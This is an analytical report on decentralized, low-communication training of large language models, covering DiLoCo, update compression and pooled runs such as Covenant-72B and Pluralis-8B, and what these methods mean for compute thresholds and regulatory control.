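Meta's cluster finished a step in about five seconds. Data centres reach this speed by giving each server several network links and sending some changes while the chips are still calculating others. Over home connections, the 350,000 exchanges in LLaMA-65B's training would take about 385 years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take eight days at four bytes per number, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

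Home computers also lack the memory for a large model, and an ordinary training run would halt whenever an owner switched one off. Even in Meta's data centre, the training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*.

### DiLoCo

The best-known way round slow links is to use them rarely. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which works in rounds:

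1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, often 500.
3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved since the round began, and the sites average these movements.
4. An outer update applies the average to the shared model, and every site starts the next round from the result.

If θ stands for the shared parameters and θ₁ to θₖ for the copies at the k sites, the average movement is

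Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θₖ)] ÷ k

The simplest outer update would subtract Δ from θ, which just averages the copies. The researchers found that this worked poorly. They got better results by adding momentum, m, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds:

m ← 0.9 × m + Δ

θ ← θ − η × (Δ + 0.9 × m)

Here η sets the size of the update. The chips inside each site still exchange data at every step over fast links, so a site can itself be a cluster.

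*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters. Eight groups of chips that communicated once every 500 steps reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 reached by eight groups that communicated at every step and used the same amount of computing. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of LLaMA-65B.

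*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) later compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on bigger models, of up to 10 billion parameters, and found a small penalty. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher for the smallest model but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion parameters. For the 10-billion-parameter model, the loss was slightly lower than ordinary training's with two copies and 0.29% higher with four. The penalty therefore grows with the number of sites and shrinks as the model gets larger.

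Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and that if the trend continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as a centralised one. The sixfold figure is a rough guess, because nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 copies of the model. That penalty would make a run expensive but not impossible.

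Communicating rarely isn't enough for home connections. At the pace of Meta's cluster, 500 steps of LLaMA-65B take about 42 minutes, but exchanging the updates would still take 9.6 hours, so developers also shrink the updates. In the method behind Covenant-72B, a model from the company Covenant AI, each site sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and rounds each to two bits. It saves what it leaves out and adds it to the next round. The compressed update is 146 times smaller than one with four bytes per number. A home user could upload one for LLaMA-65B in about four minutes, though each site also has to download everyone else's.

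In April 2026 Google researchers removed the need for sites to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program that collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a single system that could drop its broken parts. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports a real test in which the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

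### The largest pooled runs

Several start-ups have used such methods to train models on other people's chips. The last column of the table shows how many A100s could have completed each run in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Model and date | Parameters | Tokens | Who supplied the chips | Training FLOP | A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 62 |
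| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Invited contributors | 2.9 × 10^23 | 300 |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 sites at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 | 490 |
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10^22 | 27 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of this kind by both model size and compute. Frontier runs are far larger. INTELLECT-1 used about 1/360 of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost two years earlier. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute that Grok 4, xAI's model of mid-2025, is thought to have taken, and frontier runs had probably grown again by the time Covenant-72B appeared.

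Covenant-72B shows that slow communication no longer wastes much time. The sites alternated between 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, which used DiLoCo with less compression, the figure was 82%.

But contributors needed the right equipment. Epoch AI gives a price of $3 million for a rack of 72 similar chips, so the eight at each site would cost about $330,000. The sites also needed fast connections. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second, but their compression figures imply that each site had to download about 37 gigabytes in those 70 seconds, which takes more than 4 gigabits per second. The limit presumably applied to each chip rather than each site. Contributors earned rewards through a blockchain, so the project was more like a market for rented servers than a volunteer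 effort.

Pluralis-8B is a better test of what ordinary GPU owners can do. Pluralis Research split the model's layers into seven stages and gave each contributor's machine only one, so no machine needed enough memory for the whole model. The machines compressed the partial results they passed between stages to about a hundredth of the usual size. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For the same computing power, the run processed 63% as much text as a centralised run on H100s. However, 27 A100s in one room could have done the same training in 90 days.

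The models aren't very strong either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing. Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and took only about 1.8 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a developer using the best methods of March 2026 should have needed several hundred times less compute than Meta to match Llama 2. Training on scattered chips probably explains little of that gap, because Lidin and colleagues got results close to those of centrally trained models of similar size. Pooled projects seem to be behind on data and training recipes as well as compute.

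### Whether pooled runs could catch up

Epoch AI calculates that the compute of the largest pooled runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, however, the compute of the largest run grew eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but growth was likely to slow because it started from almost nothing.

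Epoch AI also says that the largest network, which trained Covenant-72B, had about 1/300 of the computing power of the largest data centres. That estimate looks about ten times too high. By Lidin and colleagues' figures, an average of 17 sites processed about 200 million tokens every 21 minutes, which works out to 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Microsoft's Atlanta site could reach more than 4,000 times that in training.

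How large such networks can grow depends mainly on how many people join. One precedent is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, which reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, it could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as many as GPT-4's training took. Training needs far more communication than simulating proteins, so the same network would manage less training than that. The other precedent is Bitcoin, whose computers and buildings are worth about $30 billion. That would buy a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a training run several times the size of Grok 4's. Bitcoin grew because it paid people to take part, and a pooled AI project would need to earn enough from its models to do the same. Epoch AI thinks pooled runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

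### Companies that link their own sites

Large companies spread training across several sites because any one site is short of electricity. They can afford private fibre, so they don't need to accept the compromises of DiLoCo. Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 across several data centres, according to Kryś and colleagues. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs split between two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept over 96% of the speed it had achieved in one building.

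Much larger distributed training runs look possible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each training step would take about five seconds. To keep the data exchange between sites under a quarter of a second, neighbouring sites would need links of 6 million gigabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. It still expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need several gigawatts, because single campuses are simpler to run.

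DiLoCo may nonetheless help these companies use smaller sites that already exist. Google's new version works over ordinary connections and can mix old and new chips in one run. In *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute*, Miller (2026) expects this to supplement the largest clusters without replacing them.

### What this does to the case for control

Training across several linked sites owned by one company hardly weakens the case for control. The smallest site in Epoch AI's plan would draw 300 megawatts, thirty times the minimum that satellites can reliably detect, and a regulator could question or fine the owner. But linking sites does make it less likely that a shortage of electricity in any one place will limit the size of training runs.

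However, regulators would have to change what they count. Executive Order 14110's cluster threshold covered only machines in one data centre with very fast links, which makes little sense when a company can train over links of a few gigabits per second. Rules that add up all the compute in a run avoid this problem. The November export rule partly addresses it by counting linked data centres together.

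Pooled training is the more serious challenge because the hardware has many owners, but so far it undermines only low compute limits. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 1/210 of California's 10^26. If the largest pooled run grows fivefold a year, it will pass those thresholds around early 2028 and mid-2029. If it grows 20-fold a year, it will pass them in spring 2027 and early 2028. Frontier models will have advanced by then, so passing the thresholds matters mainly for dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability.

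Training across scattered sites would affect MIRI's draft treaty sooner. Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft would ban training outright, and at least 70 participants contributed to it. A government enforcing such a limit would have to deal with dozens or hundreds of owners in different countries instead of a few companies. This makes MIRI's proposal to restrict research on such training more reasonable.

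The distributed training runs published so far have people in charge. Pluralis operates a service that controls which machines may join, and Covenant AI's system relies on a validator that selects which updates to accept. A court could order either company to stop. Kryś and colleagues worry that there would be no way to shut down a network with nobody in charge. They noted in 2025 that no project was fully decentralised, although some developers wanted theirs to be.

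Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across scattered chips than pretraining, because separate machines can use a slightly outdated copy of the model to generate the attempts at problems that it learns from. For INTELLECT-2, the American start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributors' machines to continue training a published 32-billion-parameter model, and generating attempts took four times as much compute as the training itself. Independent tests suggested that the new model was worse than the one it started from. Prime Intellect then trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster.

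For now, people get much more capability from downloading a finished model than from pooling their chips to train one. Kimi K3, whose weights are free, probably took 19 to 53 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B, which was trained on pooled chips. Pooled training would matter more if companies stopped publishing such models. Kryś and colleagues think it could then become an important way for capability to spread and a way to keep a few companies from controlling AI.
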